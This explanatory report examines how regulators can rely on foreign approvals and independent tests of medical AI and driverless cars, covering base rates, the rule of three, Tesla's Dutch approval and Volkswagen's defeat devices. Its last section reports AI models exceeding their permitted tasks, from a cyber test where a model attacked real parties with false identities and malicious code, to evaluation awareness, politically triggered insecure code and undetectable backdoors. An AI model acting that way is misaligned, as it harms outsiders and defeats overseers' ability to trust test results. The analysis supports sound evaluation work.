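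Of the 1,056 people and organisations that responded to the consultation, 608 supported recognition for all the devices concerned and 335 opposed it. Another 102 wanted to limit it to devices that Britain places in the same risk class as the EU does, or in a lower one. Seven of the nine patient groups that responded opposed broad recognition.

The MHRA's own paper gives some support to the nine groups, though they are a small sample. Since Brexit, the MHRA has not appointed or supervised the notified bodies that assess the riskier devices for the CE mark. It has no access to their surveillance audits or technical file reviews, and there is no agreement to share safety concerns routinely. The MHRA acknowledged that this may slow its investigations and any recalls.

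Britain will also accept EU decisions that it has no vote on. Latham & Watkins notes that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving some medical software down to Class I. If that becomes law, some AI products could carry a CE mark based on the developer's own declaration, and British hospitals could buy them.

Indefinite recognition of CE marks may mean that few companies use the reliance route. An American company that already has a CE mark for its X-ray program could sell it in Britain without going to an approved body. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the company would need the CE mark for Northern Ireland anyway, because EU device rules still apply there. The reliance route, with its additional checks, would then mainly serve companies that do not sell in Europe.

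### Why an approval may not travel

A program can perform as well abroad as at home and still be much less useful there, because diseases are more common in some places than in others. Suppose the X-ray program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it flags 90% of people who have tuberculosis and clears 90% of people who do not. The table shows the results when a hospital uses it on 1,000 people.

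| | Specialist clinic, 10% have the disease | General screening, 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | About 8% |

In the clinic, half of the program's flags are correct. In general screening, about eleven of every twelve people it flags are healthy, and they may face an anxious wait and further tests. For half of its flags to be correct in screening, the program would need a specificity of about 99.1%. An FDA clearance based on clinic data would be accurate about the software but a poor guide to its use in screening.

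Sensitivity and specificity can change too. Hospitals use different scanners, patients may arrive at a later stage of illness, and some have other conditions that look similar on an image. A product can also perform worse than its developer reported without leaving its own country. Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021). The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83.

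In a more recent study of products like the one in this example, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2024, Qin and colleagues tested 12 commercial programs for finding tuberculosis on chest X-rays. They used images from 774 people in a South African national survey, 258 of whom had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. Two programs scored about 0.9 on the same scale, so good software can work well in a new country, but the weakest scored below 0.8.

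The programs generally did worst on older people, people with HIV and people who had previously had tuberculosis. A regulator that saw only the average score would miss this, and a country with many such patients would get worse results than the average. The best threshold score for flagging a patient also varied between products, and even between versions of the same product. A hospital that installs an update but keeps the old threshold may therefore start missing cases.

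The study cannot show how many flags would be correct in ordinary screening, because Qin and colleagues chose a sample in which a third of the people had tuberculosis. Such a sample is good for comparing programs, but its tuberculosis rate is far above that of any general population.

British regulators take a similar view of the evidence AI products need. Seven developers took part in the second phase of the AI Airlock, an MHRA programme for trying out ways to regulate medical AI. According to Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou, the resulting report said that developers should gather evidence before sale with realistic conditions of use in mind. For a foreign product, those conditions are British ones, and a short trial on stored X-rays from a few British hospitals would provide better evidence than a written comparison of the British and foreign populations.

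### Switzerland's loss of mutual recognition

Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. Until 2021, the EU and Switzerland accepted each other's device assessments under a mutual recognition agreement. The agreement needed updating when the EU's new device regulation took effect on 26 May of that year, but the EU declined to update it because it first wanted Switzerland to settle a wider agreement on their relations. The Swiss government broke off talks on that wider agreement the day the regulation took effect.

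The devices were as safe as before, but Swiss manufacturers suddenly had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products, and the EU stopped recognising certificates from Swiss assessment bodies. Swiss Medtech, the industry association, estimated the initial cost at 114 million francs.

Switzerland could not easily retaliate because its hospitals depended on European products. It kept accepting CE-marked devices even though the EU no longer recognised Swiss approvals, and it required foreign makers to appoint a Swiss representative. Its regulator, Swissmedic, also lost its place in the EU's joint market surveillance. This left Switzerland in much the same position as Britain, which accepts European approvals but sees little of the evidence behind them.

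In November 2022, the Swiss parliament instructed the government to change the law so that Switzerland could also accept devices from outside Europe, particularly those authorised by the FDA. Supporters wanted a second source of supply in case European manufacturers left the small Swiss market. The instruction did not itself admit any devices, but it shows how a dispute with one partner can push a country towards relying on another.

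Politics also plays a part in Britain's choices. The British and American governments have agreed to work towards mutual recognition of device approvals, which Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou describe alongside an April 2026 deal on medicine prices and tariffs. A trade negotiator may see recognition as a useful concession. But the MHRA would have to work under the agreement, so it should be able to say whether American requirements are sufficient for British patients before the governments sign.

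### Savings, shared mistakes and lost expertise

The case for reliance is strong for ordinary devices. Fully reviewing a thermometer that Canadian officials have already examined would cost money, delay the product and probably find nothing. Britain also has too few approved bodies to review everything, according to Reed Smith. RAPS (2025) reports the MHRA's argument that accepting foreign approvals will free the domestic route for technology that is new to the world, including medical AI.

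That argument is weaker for AI products that go on sale in America first. They are new to Britain but would arrive through the reliance route, so the British assessors who are supposed to concentrate on medical AI would see only a summary of them.

Shared mistakes are the most obvious drawback, as with the Dutch assessment of Tesla's system. If the FDA overlooks a flaw in the X-ray program, an approved body that checks only the paperwork will probably overlook it too. A second independent review sometimes duplicates the first, but it also provides another chance to find a flaw. Monitoring after sale helps less than it might, because a missed case of tuberculosis looks like an ordinary late diagnosis unless somebody goes back to the original image.

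Expertise is harder to measure and slower to rebuild. Assessors learn what a bad application looks like by reading many applications. A regulator that stops reading them may keep the legal power to reject a foreign approval but gradually lose the ability to tell when it should. It would also be unprepared if its partner's standards fell, or if a political dispute abruptly ended the arrangement, as happened to Switzerland. Programmes such as the AI Airlock preserve some of this expertise, although the Airlock involves only seven developers.

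The MHRA's earlier plan contained a sensible compromise. Companies would have submitted a full dossier that officials could open if problems appeared, and reviewers could have examined clinical data for a sample of products. Sampling keeps most of the savings because most companies would never face a full review. It also gives British assessors regular practice on real files. For AI products, the sample should include the training and test data, and the MHRA should choose the products without warning the companies.

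## Working out how much an independent test can prove

When a regulator runs its own tests on a foreign product, the product will usually work nearly every time. The regulator might drive a car past 300 pedestrians, or show a program 300 X-rays from people with tuberculosis, and see no mistakes. It can use simple arithmetic to work out the most that such a result can prove, which is often less than it seems to prove.

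### The bound for a test without failures

Suppose a product fails in each trial with probability p, and the result of one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the answer is roughly p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, all 300 trials would be clean at most 5% of the time.

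One failure weakens the result by raising the 3 to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3. A tester who discards a failed run as a "technical problem" can therefore make a product look much safer than the evidence supports.

A low failure rate may still be too high for a product that people use constantly. A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions could still give one for every 333 questions. At that rate, a million similar questions a day would lead to about 3,000 dangerous answers daily.

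The bound also depends on the trials being independent and typical of real use. If a car passes the same test with a dummy 300 times in the same afternoon light, the tester learns very little about how it performs in low winter sun. The system must also behave in the test as it would in use, and it may not if it can recognise that it is being tested.

### The miles needed to match human drivers

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to driverless cars. The death rate for American drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

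The benchmark has barely changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the American rate for 2025 at 1.10, down from 1.19 in 2024, so the requirement is now about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 300 million. As human driving gets safer, a developer needs more miles to show that its system is as safe.

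Testing for less serious events takes much less driving, because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet could show it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, and the rate of reported crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without one. But these comparisons depend on good records, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. A driverless fleet that records every minor crash could therefore look worse than human drivers when it is better.

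A perfect record also requires the fewest test miles. If the fleet has some deaths and the developer wants to show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock estimate that the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

### What the Dutch mileage supports

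RDW has published two distances for Tesla's system, and the same arithmetic applies to both. The first is the 1.8 million km of European driving used to support the approval. RDW's explanation doesn't give the number of incidents over that distance, but even zero incidents would support only the claim that the rate is below one per 600,000 km.

Dutch Teslas had covered 24 million km by mid-June "without any relevant incidents". Dividing that distance by three gives an upper bound of one relevant incident per 8 million km.

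The Dutch statistics office, CBS, counted 675 road deaths in 2024 (*More road traffic deaths in 2025*). Motor vehicles covered about 137.5 billion km in the country that year, according to a provisional figure in its *Traffic performance motor vehicles; kilometres, type of vehicle, territory*. That is one death per 204 million km, so the system would need to drive about 610 million km without a death to show that it matches the average. At the pace of those first two months, Dutch Teslas would take more than four years to drive that far.

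A system much more dangerous than the average driver could easily have produced the same record. At ten times the average death rate, the expected number of deaths in 24 million km would be 1.2, and the chance of none would still be 31%.

#### The meaning of "relevant"

RDW's explanation does not define a "relevant" incident, and the value of the record depends almost entirely on that definition. The table applies Dutch averages for 2024 to the 24 million km. The injury figures come from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (2025), a letter from the Dutch infrastructure minister to parliament.

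| If "relevant" means | Average distance per case | Cases expected in 24 million km | Chance of none at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death | 204 million km | 0.12 | 89% |
| A serious injury | 17.6 million km | 1.4 | 26% |
| A moderate injury with a hospital stay | 7.3 million km | 3.3 | 4% |
| Any injury treated in an emergency department | 1.2 million km | 20 | Less than one in 100 million |

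The clean record is impressive if RDW means any injury that needed emergency treatment, but if it means deaths, an ordinary car would be expected to have a clean record too.

The lower rows make the record look better than it is, because they include many accidents that no car could have caused. In the ministry's figures, 71% of seriously injured people were cyclists, most of whom were hurt without a motor vehicle involved, for example in a fall. Leaving out all cyclists would reduce the expected number of serious injuries from 1.4 to 0.4 and raise the chance of a clean record to 67%. The right figure is somewhere in between, since cars do hit some cyclists. But even if only one in five of the emergency patients were in accidents with a motor vehicle, the chance of a clean record in the last row would be about 2%.

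"Relevant" could also mean an incident that RDW thinks the system caused. There is no published Dutch average for accidents counted that way, so nobody could make the comparison. RDW's November statement that it had not needed to intervene, reported by TecStudio, is harder still to interpret, because it could be true even if several relevant incidents had occurred.

#### Choosing a fair comparison

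The national average is also a rough benchmark for a new Tesla, because it includes lorries and twenty-year-old hatchbacks and covers every kind of road. Only 6% of road deaths happen on motorways in the 22 countries with data by road type, according to the *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* from ITF, an intergovernmental transport body. If owners switch the system on mainly for motorway journeys, a fair comparison would use the rate for recent cars on motorways. Another country should also use its own rates, because deaths per kilometre vary about fourfold between the countries ITF compares, with Norway at the low end and Czechia and the United States at the high end.

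The Dutch record also reflects the combined performance of a car and an attentive driver. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, one incident per 8 million km would mean the software makes a dangerous mistake every 80,000 km. The record would then be poor evidence that a later version is safe to drive without supervision.

An average rate can also hide who gets hurt. A system could hit more pedestrians and still improve the total by saving many of its own passengers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND calculation, the safety engineer Phil Koopman (2025) lists this kind of risk transfer and negligent driving as reasons why a net failure rate is not enough. An authority can easily check for risk transfer by asking for separate figures for people inside and outside the car.

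### Getting more from fewer trials

Most driving is uneventful, so testers learn little from most test miles. They can learn faster by concentrating on the moments when something might go wrong, but each way of doing this relies on an assumption that the test can't confirm.

#### Chosen scenarios

A tester can stage a dangerous situation on a track instead of waiting for one. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van about once in every 50,000 km of city driving. If the car handles 300 varied versions of this without a collision, it fails in fewer than 1% of such situations. These collisions should happen less than once per 5 million km. Proving the same thing would take 15 million km of ordinary driving.

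The saving depends on the assumption that a pedestrian steps out once every 50,000 km. If it happens every 5,000 km, the same 300 trials support only a weaker upper bound of one collision per 500,000 km. A host regulator can measure the rate itself by putting cameras on its own streets, and it should, because a developer's figures from Phoenix may be badly wrong for Amsterdam.

It is harder to know whether the list of scenarios is complete. A car can pass every test on the list and still fail in a situation the list omits, such as a mattress lying in the fast lane. Crash records help, but they mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers, and an autonomous system may make different ones.

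#### Simulation

A simulator can run as many trials as the test needs, so how much the test can prove depends on how often the simulator shows a safe result when the real car would crash. The real failure rate can't be higher than the simulated failure rate plus the rate of these false passes.

The rule of three also applies to the track comparisons that testers use to check a simulator. If 300 matched runs produce no false passes, the false-pass rate could still be as high as 1%. Even after a million simulator runs without a failure, the real failure rate could therefore be just over 1%, well above the limit of three in a million that those runs alone would suggest. To claim a lower rate, the developer needs other evidence that the simulator is accurate, such as separate tests of its camera and tyre models, and the authority needs access to that evidence.

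#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester choose difficult cases far more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Let f(x) be how often situation x occurs on the road, and g(x) how often the tester chooses it. The estimated failure rate is:

p̂ = (1/n) × the sum, over all n trials, of I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in trial i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight f/g reduces the influence of situations the tester has chosen too often.

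For example, suppose one junction in 1,000 is difficult, perhaps because low sun shines into the cameras. The tester runs 1,000 simulated junctions and makes half of them difficult. Each difficult junction has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each easy one 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If the system fails at 10 of the difficult junctions and none of the easy ones, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one failure per 50,000 junctions. A tester who sampled ordinary junctions would need about 500,000 to see 10 failures.

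This estimate depends on f, as the pedestrian example did. If five junctions in 1,000 are difficult, the failure rate is five times as high.

It also depends on failures being concentrated where the tester looked. A single failure at an easy junction would have added 2/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 100 times larger. Testing 500 easy junctions without a failure shows only that the system fails at fewer than 0.6% of them. The tester therefore needs an independent reason to believe that easy junctions really are easy for this system. An engineer who knows how the developer trained it may have such a reason, but an outsider who can't inspect the system usually has to guess.

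The method can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed when the assumptions hold. In a 2023 paper in Nature, Feng and colleagues trained the simulated cars around a test vehicle to make dangerous moves at well-chosen moments. They reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

#### Searches for failures

A tester can also try to make the system fail instead of measuring how often it fails. A search program might change a pedestrian's speed, clothing and starting point, keep the changes that bring the car closer to a collision, and repeat. One confirmed collision disproves a claim that the system always avoids pedestrians in those conditions, and it gives the developer something to fix.

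The number of failures a search finds is almost no evidence of how often they happen on the road, because 40 collisions may be 40 versions of the same extremely rare event.

Finding no faults in a system is stronger evidence that it has few when the test is good at finding them. One way to measure this is to plant known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the test finds. If it finds 18 out of 20, then finding none in the real system is some evidence that the system has few faults. This assumes that natural faults are about as easy to find as planted ones, which may be false for faults nobody has thought of. The method also requires the developer's cooperation, or at least a copy of the system that the tester can alter.

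### Surrogate measures

Hard braking and the other stand-ins for crashes that Tesla counted are called surrogate measures. Near misses, such as passing very close to a cyclist, are another. If a system has one near miss per 10,000 km, and one near miss in 500 becomes a crash, it has one crash per 5 million km. In 300,000 km, a tester could observe about 30 near misses but probably no crashes.

The tester can count near misses directly but needs another source for the ratio of 500 to 1. A ratio taken from human drivers may not fit a machine. Counting hard braking, for example, could overstate the danger of a cautious system that brakes hard for shadows and understate the danger of one that brakes gently because it detects cyclists too late.

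In a cautionary example from medicine, doctors in the 1980s gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known sign of higher risk. A large American trial found that two of the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo. The irregular beats predicted death among untreated patients, but reducing them with these drugs did not reduce deaths.

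To validate a surrogate measure such as near misses for automated driving, researchers would need to show that systems or software versions with fewer near misses later have fewer crashes over a much longer distance. A correlation among human drivers would not be enough. Evidence that crashes fell after an update reduced near misses would be even better. Regulators could pool data from several manufacturers to do this, since one company's fleet may have too few crashes.

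The authority should also set the definitions before it sees the results. A company that can choose the braking threshold afterwards can probably find one that makes its cars look good. The dispute over Tesla's statistics shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

### The value of an audit in kilometres

Every calculation so far has assumed that the regulator knows nothing about the product before testing it. A regulator that has audited a careful developer has good reason to expect a safer product, and it can use Bayes' rule to work out how much difference this makes. The regulator starts with the odds that the system is good, then multiplies them by how many times as likely the evidence would be from a good system as from a poor one.

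Suppose there are only two kinds of system. A good one has a serious incident every 100 million km on average, and a poor one every 10 million km. Knowing nothing about the developer, the regulator considers the two equally likely. The system then drives 24 million km without a serious incident. A good system would produce that record 79% of the time, and a poor one 9% of the time, so the odds that the system is good rise by a factor of about 8.7, which still leaves a 10% chance that it is poor.

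Now suppose an auditor has examined the developer's process, and passes 95% of developers with good systems but only 5% of those with poor ones. If the developer passes, the chance that its system is poor is 5% before any test driving and 0.6% after the same 24 million km.

The table adds two other cases. The lenient auditor also passes 95% of the good developers, but it passes half of the poor ones. In the last row, the developer refuses an audit, and the regulator believes that developers with poor systems are three times as likely to refuse as those with good systems.

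| Process evidence | Chance of a poor system before driving | After 24 million clean km | Extra clean km needed to match the rigorous audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed a rigorous audit | 5% | 0.6% | None |
| Passed a lenient audit | 34% | 6% | 26 million |
| No information | 50% | 10% | 33 million |
| Refused an audit | 75% | 26% | 45 million |

In this example, making up for a missing audit takes 33 million km of driving without a serious incident. The Dutch fleet could cover that in about three months, but during that time the public would be exposed to a system that might be poor. If serious incidents were ten times rarer for both kinds of system, every distance in the example would be ten times longer.

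The audit matters most before sale, when there is little mileage to judge the system by. With only 1.8 million clean km, a regulator that knew nothing about the developer would put the chance that the system was poor at 46%. After a rigorous audit, it would put that chance at about 4%. No realistic amount of test driving before approval could achieve the same reduction.

The percentages are invented, and real systems don't fall into just two kinds. A regulator should try several starting assumptions and see whether its decision changes. The most uncertain number is probably the rate at which auditors pass poor developers, because few auditors have a measured record. TÜV Rheinland's eight visits to PIP suggest this rate can be far higher than 5%.

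Good process evidence shouldn't make a regulator ignore bad results, either. In this example, a serious incident is ten times as likely with a poor system as with a good one, so one incident cancels the evidence from about 26 million km without a serious incident.

### What an update does to the evidence

All this evidence applies to one particular version of the software. If the developer retrains the driving model, a strict tester would start counting kilometres again from zero. With a major update every two months, and about 24 million km driven in the Netherlands between updates, the tester could never establish a bound better than one incident per 8 million km for any version of Tesla's system, even if the fleet eventually drove billions of kilometres.

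Discarding all earlier evidence after every update is too strict when the change is small. The 24 million km that RDW cites date from before the November update, which lowered the speed margin. It would be odd to discard that whole record because the cars now speed less. But there is no general formula for how much evidence remains valid after an update, because that depends on what the developer changed and what else the change affected.

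To check how much of the evidence from an old version still applies to a new one, engineers can replay recorded drives through both and compare their decisions. If the versions disagree at only a few hundred moments, engineers can examine each one, and much of the old evidence can carry over. However, a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different decision. If a version edges forward at a junction where the recorded car waited, the next driver might brake, and the rest of the recording would no longer apply.

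Evidence about the developer's release process is useful here too. The system that passed a rigorous audit and then drove 24 million clean km had a 0.6% chance of being poor. If one update in 20 turns a good system into a poor one, the next update raises that chance to 5.6%, slightly higher than before the cars had driven at all. If the developer's checks are good enough that only one update in 200 does so, the chance rises to about 1.1%. A regulator can't tell from the old version's mileage which kind of developer it is dealing with, so it has to examine how the company tests its updates or test each important update itself.

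## Checking whether a system behaves differently when it is tested

Every product test assumes that the product will behave in use as it does in the test. This is a safe assumption for a brake or a valve, which can't detect that it is being tested. But software can receive different signals in a laboratory than on a street, and its behaviour can depend on them, so a thousand clean trials may show only how it behaves under test.

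### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the American emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory. A driver follows a published pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The fixed pattern lets an authority compare cars, but the test is easy to recognise because the wheels turn at known speeds for a known time and the driver doesn't steer.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software checked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company in September 2015. When these matched the test, the car ran its full emissions controls. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The notice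 covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, so the cars had been passing official tests for years.

A small study revealed the gap. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from European-designed diesel cars on American roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them along set routes in California. One car also covered nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

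*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, generally met the standard, which made faulty instruments an unlikely explanation. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its own laboratory. The project award was about $69,000, according to slides from West Virginia University's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019). That is less than a fifth of what RDW billed Tesla.

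The road tests showed that the cars were dirtier on the road than in certification tests, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software fix in December 2014, but California's regulator found that the repaired cars still emitted too much. The two agencies then had to use their power over market entry to get an explanation, refusing to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports.

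#### The new test rules

A week after its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might run extra tests to look for such software, under any conditions a car could meet in normal use, but it did not say what the tests would be.

The EU added a road test with portable instruments to its type approval, starting with new car types in September 2017. At first, the test allowed diesel cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The EU also replaced its old laboratory cycle with one closer to real driving. The UK government's *Vehicle emissions testing programme* expected both changes to narrow the gap between laboratory and road emissions, but warned that it could grow again. An EU working group was already preparing the road test before the scandal (ICCT, 2014), so the scandal was not the only reason for it. A 2018 law let the European Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers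 up to €30,000 per car.

### Three causes of the same gap

A difference between test and use does not prove that anyone cheated. In ICCT's 2014 analysis, 15 diesel cars driven on 97 trips emitted on average about seven times the EU limit. The British programme also found large gaps in cars from many manufacturers, but no evidence that companies outside the Volkswagen group had used software like Volkswagen's to recognise the test.

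Many of those manufacturers had tuned their cars to a known test. The laboratory was warm, for instance, so a car whose emissions controls weakened in cold weather could still pass. Manufacturers said that weakening the controls protected the engine. Whether such tuning counts as cheating is partly a legal question. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that software that ran the full controls only between 15 and 33 °C was a prohibited defeat device.

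A learned system can also treat a test differently without anyone intending it. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a program to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from several American hospitals. Although nobody had asked it to, the program could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. This helped its score because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than others. The program often did worse on images from hospitals it had not seen.

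| Cause | What happens when the tester changes the test | What the developer's records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design | Behaviour may change abruptly when one sign of the test disappears, even if the task is no harder | A specification, setting or set of training examples for tests, and staff who knew its purpose |
| Tuning to a known test | Performance usually declines as conditions move away from the published ones | Development targets based on the test, and many practice runs of it |
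| Unintended learning | Behaviour may depend on details that no engineer chose | Training that happened to reward the difference, with no instruction to create it |

The middle column can only make a given cause more or less likely. Learned behaviour can also change abruptly, and a developer could deliberately train a difference into a model without writing any code that mentions a test. Distinguishing the first cause from the third usually requires training records or staff testimony.

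A host regulator can refuse a dangerous product without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to decide what to do next. Retraining might fix an accidental fault, whereas deliberate deception casts doubt on everything else the developer has submitted.

### AI models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search this text for remarks about being tested. The search misses any recognition the model does not write down.

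#### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used a simulated network to measure how well models could attack computer networks. It left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, the models took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

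In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty task description made the challenge appear impossible by the permitted route, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

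AISI then tested whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had already failed to reach its permitted target. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
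| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence how much of the improvement was real.

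The two zeros in the table also mean different things. When Opus 5.5 stopped, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

A model can also conclude that its surroundings are fake, which makes misconduct in a test harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. They were, and the model might behave better on a real network. But in July, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated when they were real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

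#### Asking the model

A regulator cannot rely on asking a model what it would do. The AISI researchers tried this by replaying the July incident in a simulation. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more of this evidence, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in all 25 replays that contained the full set. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

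Five of the other six models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models. Even so, a developer should not use a model's answers about its conduct in a safety case as a substitute for observing that conduct.

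#### How much a good result is worth

When a model mentions a test and then behaves well, the test record cannot show whether it is safe or behaves well only under observation. The model may be safe, just as many learner drivers who check their mirrors more often during a driving test go on to drive carefully.

Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without misconduct but says in 240 of them that it might be in a test. A cautious regulator could count only the other 60, which, by the rule of three, raises the upper bound on the rate of misconduct from about 1% to about 5%. Even 5% may be too low, since the model may have recognised the test in some of the 60 without saying so.

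There is some evidence that the newer models really have improved. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cyber tests. One of the faults behind these incidents was the models' tendency to twist evidence in favour of continuing a task. Anthropic found that adding training on good conduct reduced this tendency on an evaluation it had kept out of training, so the training may account for part of the drop in attacks.

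However, Anthropic also built a simulation of one incident, in which Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models attempted delivery in 1% of runs or fewer. The tests counted different actions in different situations, so neither figure is wrong, but regulators could reach opposite decisions if each saw only one of them. The 30% is also hard to interpret because the newer models took the harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation only after stating that the setting was simulated.

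### Political words and insecure code

A product can also behave differently for different users, and a standard test may never include the words that trigger the difference. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported an example in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that can write software.

CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of who the software was for or where it would be used, and ran each combination five times. It ran the model directly, so the filters in DeepSeek's online service could not affect the answers. When the request contained no politically sensitive words, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. The figure was 27.2% when the request said the software was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China,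 while the Western models CrowdStrike tested almost always complied.

DeepSeek could have trained the model to write worse code for certain groups, but CrowdStrike thought this unlikely. It suggested instead that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had given it negative associations with these words, which affected the code it wrote. This is plausible, because other researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. A third possibility is that any unusual and irrelevant detail makes the code worse.

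Chance could also explain part of the Tibet figure. Each description had 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 flawed programs, against about 48 at the normal rate. Any one description would reach 68 by luck about once in 1,000 times. With 121 descriptions, the probability that at least one would is about 11%. This matters more if CrowdStrike highlighted Tibet because its rate was high than if it had already expected the effect there.

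A regulator could easily test these explanations, because anyone can download the model. It could repeat the Tibet requests with new programming tasks, add requests that name remote regions that are not politically sensitive, and run the same requests on the base model that DeepSeek started from. If the effect appeared only after DeepSeek's later training and only with sensitive names, chance and distraction would be poor explanations, though the results would not show whether DeepSeek intended the effect.

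### Hidden behaviour that testing cannot find

A hostile developer could train a model to respond differently to secret inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that this can be hidden so well that a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would not find, in any practical amount of time, a single input on which the altered model differs from one trained honestly.

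The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that certain standard cryptographic methods are secure. A second result in the paper covers testers who can also inspect the model's weights, but it applies only to some simple kinds of model and needs a stronger assumption.

By the rule of three, a clean test record therefore limits how often a product fails by accident in ordinary use, but not what happens when somebody who knows the secret input uses it. The theorem shows that such hidden behaviour is possible, but it is no reason to think that any particular product contains it. The conduct AISI found in Mythos 5 was not hidden in this way, and researchers could study it by reading the model's reasoning.

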